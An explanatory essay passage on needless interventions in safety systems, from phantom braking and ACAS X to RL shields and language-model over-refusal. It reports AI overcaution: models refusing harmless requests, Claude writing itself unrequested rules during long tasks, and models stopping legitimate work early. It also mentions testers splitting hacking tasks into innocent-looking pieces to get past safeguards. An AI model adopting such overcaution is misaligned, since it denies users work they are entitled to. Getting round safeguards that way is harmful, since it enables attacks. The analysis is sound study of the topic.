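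The investigation covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints, and Tesla's own records brought the total to 25,900 incidents after duplicates were removed. Typically the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver pressed the accelerator to override the braking. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds averages 0.34 g, more than FMVSS 127 would allow in its track test. NHTSA identified no crashes and judged the demonstrated hazard low, but it said that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

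With no crashes in 25,900 incidents, the rule of three puts the probability that a reported incident leads to a crash below about 1 in 8,600 at 95% confidence, if the records are complete. That is much lower than the invented 1 in 1,000 for injuries. However, this bound applies to a brief loss of speed that the driver can cancel, and false emergency braking can slow the car much harder.

The reports are not enough to calculate the number of incidents per mile. If each car had driven 48,000 miles since 2022, there would have been one report per 1.3 million miles, but a driver may report one incident in ten or none, and the summary does not show how many of those miles involved cruise control. Complaints to NHTSA also surged around a related recall and news coverage. They fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. In early 2022, Tesla had released software updates aimed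 at the problem, which may explain much of the decline, though owners may also have grown used to the behaviour or stopped reporting it.

### The test-car death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had equipped with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*:

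| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the driving system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Changed the classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Planned to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Identified a bicycle fully in its path and began to suppress braking |
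| 0.2 | 40 mph | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

Uber had added the one-second suppression because its system often detected emergencies that did not exist, and the company did not want the car to brake or swerve violently in response. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. Like the time delay on the process heater's pressure trip, the pause used up time that might be needed to respond to a real demand. If a collision was still avoidable after the pause, the car could brake hard. If not, it only alerted the operator and slowed down gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact.

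When the one-second suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Stopping from 43 mph at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared takes about 26 metres. By a rough calculation, full braking from the start of the suppression would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. The actual speed would have been higher because brakes take a few tenths of a second to build up force. Removing the suppression alone would probably not have prevented the collision, but it could have made it much more survivable.

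The earlier failure to recognise Herzberg mattered more. To stop from 44 mph, the car had to begin full braking about 1.4 seconds before impact, and it had detected her more than four seconds before that. Each time the system changed her classification, it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's lane. Uber had also not designed the system to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

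The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with the factory system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product, but the NTSB also concluded that disabling the factory system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. Disabling it therefore seems to have mattered more than the suppression. Uber said it did so because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from two systems, and it did not give avoiding false alarms as a reason.

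The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Uber relied on the operator to act during the second in which the system suppressed braking, but the system alerted her only after that second had passed. An immediate alert would have given her one more second to react, and a false alert would have been far less dangerous than false braking. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests.

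## Aircraft collision avoidance and formal limits on needless intervention

A system that never runs satisfies any specification that only requires it to avoid unsafe states. For example, an airliner that stays in its hangar has no mid-air collisions. A specification for a useful system therefore needs a second requirement, and engineers in aviation and computer science have tried several ways of writing one.

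### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide the requirements on a program's behaviour into safety properties and liveness properties, terms that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977 for proofs about programs. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as the pressure in a pipe exceeding 139 bar. A violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo it.

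A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the plant restarting after every shutdown. No finite record can show a violation, because the restart may still come. A plant that stays shut down forever satisfies the safety property about pressure but violates this liveness property. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later proved that any requirement on a single run of a program combines a safety property and a liveness property.

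Liveness alone does little to limit spurious trips. A plant that trips falsely every morning and restarts every afternoon still meets the requirement that it always restart eventually. A stricter rule, such as "no more than two false trips in any year", is a safety property because the third trip violates it at a definite moment. The spurious trip rate in IEC 61511 is neither kind of property because it is an average over all possible runs, so a single run cannot prove or disprove it. A specification has to include a count, a probability or a penalty to limit needless intervention.

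### A collision warning computed from costs

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues resolution advisories, which tell airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. TCAS works on board, separately from the conflict alerts that air traffic controllers see. It projects both flight paths in straight lines and issues an advisory if the aircraft would soon pass too close to each other. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots comply.

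Many TCAS advisories are needless. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports more than four years of US monitoring in which most advisories came during normal, safe flight. About half occurred when two aircraft were flying 500 feet apart in altitude and the pilots were keeping their distance by eye. These are false demands rather than equipment faults, because the aircraft really are close. James Kuchar says in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) that "the system is safe but tends to give false alarms", and that aircraft fly close together more often now than when engineers designed TCAS in the 1980s.

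TCAS is hard to improve because it consists of many interlocking rules, and a change to one can affect alerts and collisions in unexpected ways. The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore backed a successor, ACAS X, whose developers compute the logic instead of writing it by hand:

1. They describe an encounter by a few numbers: the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the last advisory, and the seconds left until the aircraft could be close horizontally.
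2. A probabilistic model predicts what may happen next after each possible advisory, or after none. It includes random changes in the other aircraft's path and varying delays before the pilot responds.
3. The developers assign a large cost to a near-collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign small costs to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing it.
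4. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach and stores the expected cost of every option in a table.

Once a second, ACAS X estimates the situation, looks up the options and chooses the one with the lowest penalty. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages each option's penalty over the situations the aircraft might be in. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) notes that the system issues no alerts when no advisory is needed, to avoid distracting the pilot.

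Suppose, for illustration, that a collision avoidance system assigns a penalty of 1 to a near-collision and 0.01 to an advisory. If the probability of a near-collision is *p* without an advisory and *q* with one, the expected penalty is *p* without the advisory and *q* + 0.01 with it. An advisory is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of a near-collision by more than 0.01.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Cost without an advisory | Cost with an advisory | Better choice |
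|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate danger | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.015 | Advise |
| Slight danger | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.014 | Stay silent |
| Too late to avoid | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.900 | 0.905 | Stay silent |

The last row may seem counterintuitive because the decision depends on how much the advisory helps, not on how great the danger is. In a simplified example by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the best logic gives no advisory in the last five seconds because the pilot needs five seconds to respond. The actual ACAS X model allows for some pilots reacting faster.

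A system that looks more than one step ahead can also choose to wait. Suppose an immediate advisory would leave a near-collision probability of 0.002, for a total cost of 0.012 once the advisory's own cost of 0.01 is included. If the system waits a few seconds, there is a 70% chance that the aircraft drift safely apart. Otherwise it issues a late advisory, with a near-collision probability of 0.01. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × (0.01 + 0.01), or 0.006, so waiting is the better choice at these costs. It raises the probability of a near-collision from 0.002 to 0.003 but avoids 70% of the advisories. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Waiting also makes the system less likely to send the pilot the wrong way and then have to reverse the advisory.

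### Fewer alerts and less risk

Three publications compare successive versions of ACAS X with TCAS. Kochenderfer and colleagues tested an early version, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reproduces government figures for a later one, and EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) evaluates the version for large aircraft in European traffic.

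| Comparison | Advisories | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 40% fewer | Collision risk 47% lower |
| *Adaptive Stress Testing* | 52% fewer | Near-collision risk 17–54% lower |
| EUROCONTROL | About 60% fewer | Safety benefit 16–24% greater if pilots comply |

The 2012 figures are the least reliable. The article reports a safety improvement of 54%, but its risk ratios of 0.0480 and 0.0896 imply 46%, so the 54% is probably the share of TCAS's risk that remained. The alert counts in its chart also add up to a smaller reduction than 40%. In the 2018 figures, the 17% comes from 75 million simulated encounters and the 54% from a special set of 100,000, so the 17% is probably the better guide to ordinary traffic.

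The new logic is not better in every case. In 2012 it issued 38% more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways. EUROCONTROL found that it issued advisories in 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In all the encounters without an advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL's simulations showed no harm to safety. All these comparisons depend on simulated pilots. EUROCONTROL also recommends monitoring the system in service, because future traffic may bring risks absent from the encounters it simulated. Monitoring is fairly easy because both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every resolution advisory they issue. FlightGlobal reports that European Union law now accepts either system on airliners with more than 19 seats.

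TCAS was not making the best use of its information, so better logic could reduce both needless alerts and near-collisions. Once the logic is as good as the sensors and the model allow, any further cut in alerts reduces safety, as in the heater example, where valves that closed falsely less often also failed more often. *Adaptive Stress Testing* lists the need for an acceptable alert rate, along with sensor noise and slow pilots, among the reasons the risk of a near-collision cannot be zero.

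### A cap or a price

IEC 61511 caps false trips, while the ACAS X calculation penalises alerts. With a cap, the designer minimises the number of missed dangers, M, while keeping the number of false alerts, F, at or below a limit. With a penalty, the designer minimises M + *p*F, where *p* is the harm of one false alert as a fraction of the harm of one missed danger. ACAS X actually penalises every advisory, justified or not, but real dangers are so rare that the difference is small.

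A design that is best for a given penalty per false alert is also best under a matching cap on false alerts. Suppose the best design at a penalty of 0.01 gives 500 false alerts a year. No other design with 500 or fewer can miss fewer dangers, because it would then have a lower total penalty and would itself be the best design.

The reverse is not always true. Consider three invented designs:

| Design | False alerts per year | Missed dangers per year |
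|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2 |
| B | 400 | 8 |
| C | 100 | 10 |

Under a cap of 500 false alerts, the designer chooses B. But no fixed weight on false alerts leads to B, because B is better than A only if a false alert counts as more than 0.01 of a missed danger, and better than C only if it counts as less than about 0.0067. A cap and a weight can reach the same designs when each further cut in false alerts adds at least as many missed dangers per alert removed as the one before. Here, removing the first 600 alerts adds six missed dangers, or one per 100 alerts, and removing the next 300 adds only one per 150. Gaps like this are common in hardware, where the choice may be between one valve and two. Software with a finely adjustable threshold usually has a smoother trade-off, so the choice between a cap and a weight matters less.

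Even when a fixed penalty for each alert and a fixed cap on alerts initially lead to the same design, they respond differently to change. If air traffic grows so that every kind of encounter becomes twice as common, the penalty leaves the alerting logic unchanged, and alerts and near-collisions both double. Under the cap, the designer has to make the system less sensitive, so near-collisions more than double. The penalty makes more sense if each alert does a fixed amount of harm, such as disrupting an approach, and the cap makes more sense if pilots stop complying above a certain number of alerts, though the hospital studies did not find such a number.

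A cap on false alerts also doesn't show how many more dangers will be missed because of it. In the example, a regulator who lowers the cap from 1,000 false alerts to 400 accepts six more missed dangers a year. If each false alert instead carries a fixed penalty, such as 0.01, that figure doesn't show whether a pilot will hear one needless alert a month or ten a day. A fixed penalty also treats the fiftieth alert as no more harmful than the first, which is doubtful if the harm comes from lost trust.

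The developers of ACAS X used both a penalty for alerts and target alert rates. Their calculation required the penalty, but experts also set target rates for some kinds of alert, and the engineers adjusted the logic and simulated it again until the results were acceptable. Katz and colleagues report that this tuning took 15 months. They also describe ways to infer the balance between alerts and collisions that regulators, manufacturers and pilots' associations want, which is easier than asking them directly how many alerts are as bad as one collision.

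### Shields

ACAS X accepts some risk of collision in exchange for fewer alerts. A shield, by contrast, is a monitor that prevents every danger that can arise in its model, while intervening as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program may choose dangerous actions during or after learning. The shield either gives it a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

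Alshiekh and colleagues set two requirements for a shield. *Correctness* means that the program and shield together never violate the safety specification. *Minimum interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains that correctness is not enough because a shield could achieve it by replacing every action with one from a controller already known to be safe, which would leave the learned program with no influence.

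An algorithm builds a shield by modeling the task as a game between the controller and the environment. It finds every state from which the controller can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits any action that is certain to lead to one of these states.

One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a 100-litre hot water tank, where the program learns to save energy by choosing when to open the inlet valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry. Water enters at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and leaves at up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

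If the valve opens with 93 litres in the tank, at most 6 litres can enter before it may close again, which brings the level to 99. Starting from 94, the level could reach 100. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes and before it may open again. Between these levels, the program can open or close the valve whenever the three-second rule allows.

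Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on a robot in a grid, a simulated car and a computer game. The shielded programs did at least as well as the unshielded ones and often learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, whereas the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. These results are encouraging evidence that a shield's interference need not hurt performance, but the tasks were small and the researchers could model them well, in the robot's case exactly.

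### Why a cautious model causes more intervention

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, but only relative to the model of the environment. A shield has to guard against everything the model permits, including events that never happen in reality.

Suppose the engineers are unsure about the water pressure, so their model allows an inflow of up to 4 litres a second when the true maximum is 2. Under the model, up to 12 litres could flow in over three seconds, so the shield has to block the valve from opening above 87 litres instead of 93. Any block between 88 and 93 litres is needless, although the proof of correctness is still valid. If the model allowed 33 litres a second, no correct shield would exist, because the valve could not safely open even with 1 litre in the tank.

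Underestimating the inflow is more dangerous. If the true inflow can reach 3 litres a second, a shield built for 2 will let the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank may overflow. The proof does not cover this case because the model excluded it. Engineers who are unsure of the inflow therefore have good reason to choose the more cautious model, despite the extra interventions. A flow meter would let the shield distinguish high inflow from low, which would reduce needless interventions without reducing safety.

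The extra advisories that ACAS X issues on parallel approaches show a similar effect, though the system is not a shield with a proof of correctness. Its developers had not modelled these approaches separately, because they are risky only if someone makes a mistake. The logic therefore could not account for both pilots intending to follow their own runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested that fixing this might require more information from the other aircraft.

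The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues also do not account for how likely a danger is, so they block even an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a violation. Newer shields can accept a chosen level of risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests them in a small simulated world where a program has to cross slippery ground without sliding into lava. The chosen risk threshold determines how far from the lava the shield keeps the program. The threshold affects how many needless interventions occur, but it only limits danger and sets no maximum for those interventions.

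### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, extends the idea of a proof relative to a model to AI systems in general. A guaranteed-safe system needs a world model that describes how its actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against both. The verifier may produce either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes.

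That advice is sound for safety, but it creates the same problem as the overestimated inflow. Suppose a system may act only if the verifier can show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. The true risk of some action is 1 in 10,000, but with the cautious world model the verifier can show only that it is below 1 in 100. The system then has to refuse an action that is ten times safer than required, or fall back on something more limited, such as a weaker model.

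A guarantee against violations does not limit how often a system intervenes needlessly. If doing nothing satisfies the specification, a system that always does nothing will never violate it. A specification can prevent this by also requiring the useful result, as the rule against running dry does for the water tank. This is harder for a general assistant, because nobody can list in advance every task it ought to complete.

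Recent work on shields offers some ways to measure the loss. *Towards Responsible AI* defines a shield as minimally correct if it intervenes only where every other correct shield would have to. It suggests assigning each intervention a numerical penalty and looking for the correct shield with the lowest penalty, so that blocking a trivial action could count as less serious than blocking an important one.

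*Follow the STARs* (2025) applies shields to liveness properties, for which minimum interference is harder to define. A delivery robot that must keep returning to its charger has no deadline for each return, so no single intervention is strictly necessary. The paper instead measures how far the shield changes the robot's likely behaviour and how often, on average, the shield forces a choice that the robot's program rates as worse.

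With a measure like this, a specification could limit both errors, for instance by requiring a violation risk below 1 in 1,000 and use of the fallback on no more than 2% of harmless tasks. The two limits may be incompatible. If the verifier can prove only 90% of harmless tasks safe, the system has to use the fallback for the other 10%, and the developers must improve the world model or the verifier, or relax one of the limits.

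## Over-refusal in language models

A language model trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuses some harmless ones that resemble them. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game that a model may refuse because it contains the word "kill". A model can also refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes an example of a model refusing to translate a harmless sentence.

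Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal or exaggerated safety. It happens because the model has learned a poor test for danger, not because something has broken, so it is more like a flame detector that reacts to sunlight than a valve that closes by itself.

### How a model learns to refuse too much

Developers teach refusal after a model has learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model does much of the comparing using written principles. Both methods reward the model for refusing harmful requests, but what the model learns depends on the examples. If nearly every training request with the word "kill" deserves a refusal, the model can earn about as much reward by reacting to the word as by judging the user's intention,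 and training does little to teach it the difference.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, cites research that traces safety failures to overgeneralization from words or meanings. Overgeneralization from meanings is harder to fix. A list of exceptions could cover phrases like "kill a process", but it wouldn't help a parent who asks which household products would poison a toddler, because that question really is about poison.

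One remedy is to add training examples that share words or topics with harmful requests but should be answered. Other remedies leave the training unchanged. Activation steering changes the model's internal values while it processes a request, to make refusal less likely. *Please refuse to answer me!* instead changes how the model picks each token (a word or part of a word). The model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Many refusals open with a phrase like "I'm sorry", so making that opening less likely can turn a refusal into an answer.

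A method that reduces refusals equally for every request also produces more answers to harmful ones, much as raising a trip point makes a shutdown system miss more real demands. Such methods can reduce both errors only if they reduce refusals more for harmless requests than for harmful ones.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

The first widely used test was XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, including prompts that use words with two meanings and questions about violence in games or historical events. Another 200 prompts look similar but are unsafe, so a model that answers everything or refuses everything will score badly on one of the two sets. Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22% when it ran with its original system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. It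 refused far fewer without that system prompt.

Two hundred and fifty handwritten prompts cannot measure low refusal rates well, since a single refusal is already 0.4%. Cui and colleagues therefore automated the writing for OR-Bench in 2024. A language model wrote harmful requests and then rewrote them so that they only sounded harmful, and three other models voted on whether each rewrite was safe to answer. OR-Bench has 80,000 of these prompts in ten categories, including a harder set of about 1,000, plus 600 prompts that are harmful.

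Cui and colleagues found that models that refused harmful prompts more often generally also refused harmless ones more often. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean that both rates ranked the models in the same order. Claude models of the time were safe but refused a lot, while Mistral's models answered most requests, including many harmful ones.

That correlation may reflect how developers trained their models in 2023 and 2024 more than an inherent tradeoff between safety and helpfulness, though it is often taken as proof of one. If a model cannot tell two requests apart, its developer can only choose whether it answers both or neither. A model that distinguishes requests more accurately can do well on both safety and helpfulness, just as the better logic in ACAS X reduced both needless alerts and near-collisions.

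### Who decides that a request is harmless?

*Beyond Over-Refusal* introduces two newer benchmarks, XSB for single prompts and MS-XSB for conversations. In one of its conversations, a language learner gives several instructions, and the model follows the earlier ones but then refuses a safe prompt. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* measures both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across several families of benchmarks.

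None of these benchmarks measures the rate of over-refusal in ordinary use, because their prompts were written or selected as likely to cause it. If a model refuses 5% of such prompts, and one ordinary request in 200 resembles them, the model needlessly refuses about one ordinary request in 4,000. The one in 200 is hypothetical, and only a developer with access to real conversations could measure the actual proportion.

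Counting refusals also takes some judgment. Researchers can search an answer for phrases such as "I cannot" or ask another language model to classify it. A phrase search counts an answer as a refusal even if it apologizes and then helps, and it misses an answer that avoids the question without using any of those phrases. XSTest has a separate category for partial refusals, which a simple refusal rate doesn't distinguish.

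The hardest part of measuring over-refusal is agreeing on what is harmless. OR-Bench relies on votes by language models, which may share the blind spots of the models being tested. People also disagree. In one case from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the model declined to give a drug dose for injection but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic counts answers with this much procedural detail as failures, even when they discourage drug use, and calls its grading deliberately conservative. A drug counselor might well consider it a failure to refuse that advice. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the next version's somewhat lower safety scores and suspects that the model is often right and the grading rubric wrong.

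### Rates in 2026

Anthropic's card of September 2026 gives error rates on harmless and harmful prompts for five recent models. Both sets of prompts cover the same 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the harmless ones are about sensitive subjects but appropriate to answer. Anthropic tested the models through its API for software developers without a system prompt, and also with the system prompt of its consumer service, claude.ai. The table converts Anthropic's scores for harmful prompts into failure rates, so lower is better in every column.

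| Model | Harmless refused, API | Harmless refused, claude.ai | Harmful mishandled, API | Harmful mishandled, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not offered | 2.91% | not offered |

The system prompt shifts every model's balance between mishandling harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. With it, Fable 5.1 mishandles 486 fewer of every 10,000 harmful prompts but refuses 34 more of every 10,000 harmless ones. Most developers would probably accept that trade-off.

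Differences between models don't follow the same pattern. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 handles harmful prompts as well as Fable 5 but makes a little over half as many needless refusals, and it beats Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on both measures. Across these four models, the rank correlation between safety and over-refusal is zero. Four models from one company are far too few to overturn the OR-Bench result, but they show that a model can be more cautious than another without being safer.

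Fable 5.1 may still over-refuse occasionally, even though its measured rate was zero. The margin of error on its claude.ai figure implies roughly 35,000 graded answers. If the API test was about as large, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the true rate for similar prompts. But translations of one prompt are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The same model had higher rates on some other tests in the card. It refused 2.1% of prompts in a test that asks for opposing political arguments on 150 topics. As a coding agent, it failed to help with 1.6% of security tasks that were benign or had both good and bad uses, such as analyzing the output of a penetration test (an authorized attempt to break into a system). In another test, it refused none of 300 harmless questions about elections.

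That coding test has 61 malicious prompts and 61 permitted ones, each run ten times. Opus 5 failed to help with 0.3% of permitted tasks but refused only 83.6% of malicious ones. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both refused 90.7% of the malicious prompts, but Sonnet 5 failed on 3.1% of permitted tasks and Mythos 5 on 1.0%. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it reported that the model refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more often.

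All these figures cover refusals by the model itself and exclude the separate safety classifiers that block some requests in the public product. Comparing them with older figures is also risky. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a review of a late-2025 model, quotes over-refusal rates of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic updates its tests between releases, and older models' scores change when it reruns them. Comparisons between companies are even harder where each writes its own prompts and grading rules.

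### Grading the answer instead of the request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried to escape the choice between answering and refusing. Conventional refusal training teaches a model to judge whether the user's request is harmful, then either help or decline. Safe-completion training grades what the model writes. It has two stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples in which it reasons about the safety policy before answering.
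2. In reinforcement learning, unsafe answers lose reward in proportion to how severe the harm could be. Answers gain reward for helping, either directly with the task or indirectly, for instance by suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

Suppose someone asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, and suppose the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1.

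| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Names the products to keep apart and explains what to do after exposure | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Also explains how to produce as much gas as possible | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Training pushes the model toward the middle answer, which most people who ask this would want. The same reward should reduce over-refusals caused by a single word. A question about killing a process sounds violent, but an answer that lists the commands for stopping a program clearly isn't, so grading the answer gives better evidence than grading the question alone.

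OpenAI tested the training method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which uses it, with the earlier o3. It reports that the method made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both harmless and harmful applications, made the remaining failures less severe, and substantially increased helpfulness. Human and automated evaluators both preferred the new answers. The controlled experiments are better evidence than the comparison with o3, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. OpenAI was also assessing its own method.

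A method can improve both safety and helpfulness by adding an option that refusal training lacks, the partial answer. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same dual-use question and 10 of them intend harm. A full answer is worth 1 unit to each harmless user, and each harmful user does 200 units of damage with it. Answering in full gives 990 − 2,000, a loss of 1,010, and refusing everyone gives zero. If a partial answer keeps 60% of the value and allows 5% of the damage, it gives 594 − 100, a gain of 494. A partial answer is like cutting off the pure oxygen to a sulphur recovery unit while the unit keeps running on air.

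The gain disappears when harmless users need the dangerous detail. If the partial answer keeps only 5% of the value, the total is slightly below −50, and refusing is better. A toxicologist who needs exact quantities may be worse off under safe completion than with a refusal-trained model that accepted the stated purpose and answered fully. An overcautious partial answer is also harder to detect than a refusal. A developer could report fewer refusals while users receive more vague answers, so a fair test has to measure how much of the needed information users get.

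Users can also combine partial answers into something harmful. Testers hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards split hacking tasks into innocent-looking pieces, and in four sessions they produced a working exploit with a weaker model's help. A grader that reads one answer at a time would have had little reason to flag most of the pieces.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach. It keeps the boundary between answered and refused requests, but steers refusals toward explanations and constructive alternatives. The number of over-refusals stays roughly the same, but each is less of a problem for the user, who at least learns what the model would help with.

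### Rules that Claude sets for itself

Benchmarks mostly test short exchanges, but a coding or research agent may take hundreds of steps on one task. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a needless refusal, a 500-step task has a 39% chance of at least one.

In November 2026, users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects, and some suspected sabotage. Edwin Arbus, who handles product and community communication at Anthropic, replied on X. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), he denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work and attributed part of the problem to "overcaution". During a long task, Claude may write itself extra rules that the user never asked for and may not know about, and keep following them after they stop being useful.

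Anthropic saw this in Fable 5, in Opus 5.5 and in its own internal work. It is preparing a fix for later models but has given no date. Until then, Anthropic recommends asking Claude to review the rules Claude has set and delete the unnecessary ones. Whereas IEC 61511 requires a plant to have procedures for clearing every bypass, a long-running agent seems to need a routine check that clears old restrictions.

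*Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures it attributes to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of sessions of medium and high difficulty, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changing the instructions and the software around the model reduced these early stops.

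These figures do not separate over-refusal from causes of early stopping that have nothing to do with caution, such as a model wrongly thinking the work is done, so they cannot be read as over-refusal rates. They do suggest that a model can score close to zero on refusal benchmarks and still leave a lot of legitimate work undone.

The users' suspicion had some basis. For two days in June, Anthropic had secretly limited Fable 5's help with building advanced AI models. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". The iXBT article also reports that Anthropic deliberately trained the 5.2 models to be weaker at some skills that could speed up AI development, but said that ordinary programming and machine-learning research should not suffer. Users can hardly tell a deliberate limit from a needless rule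 or a mistake. A visible notice for each deliberate restriction, like those Anthropic introduced after June for blocked requests, removes at least one of these explanations.

### What an unanswered question costs

The benchmarks count refusals but do not measure what happens to the people who asked, so they give no estimate of the injuries, lost court cases or break-ins that an answer would have prevented. The argument that needless refusals cause serious harm rests mostly on which questions models refuse. Opus 4.5's needless refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. People who ask harmless questions about those subjects include emergency planners, network defenders, and workers who want to know whether an employer may keep their passports.

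The way over-refusal can cause harm is clearest in security, where defenders and attackers often need the same analysis, but a defender responding to a break-in has less time to look for it elsewhere. Sonnet 5 failed on 3.1% of permitted security tasks. Most such failures would probably delay the user by a few minutes, because the user can rephrase the request or explain its purpose. During an attack, the damage from a failure depends on what else the defender has available.

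Medical questions are harder to assess. Someone who intends to inject a drug may do so whether or not the model explains how to reduce the danger. If training makes the model withhold that explanation, the safety score rises but the person may be worse off. Finding out whether this happens often enough to matter would take a study of what users do after a refusal.

Engadget reports that researchers affected by the hidden limits in June complained about paying for answers that Anthropic had degraded without telling them. If Anthropic had openly refused, they could have switched to another tool at once and wasted less.

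### When a needless refusal is worth it

Some over-refusal is justified whenever the possible harm is much greater than the value of an answer. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm an answer would do if it is, and *V* the value of an answer to a harmless user. Refusing is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*. If the harm is 10,000 times the value, as it might be for advice on a chemical weapon, the model should refuse once *p* exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Refusing is still right near that threshold, even though almost all the refused requests are harmless. If the harm is only twice the value, the model should refuse only once *p* exceeds 1 in 3.

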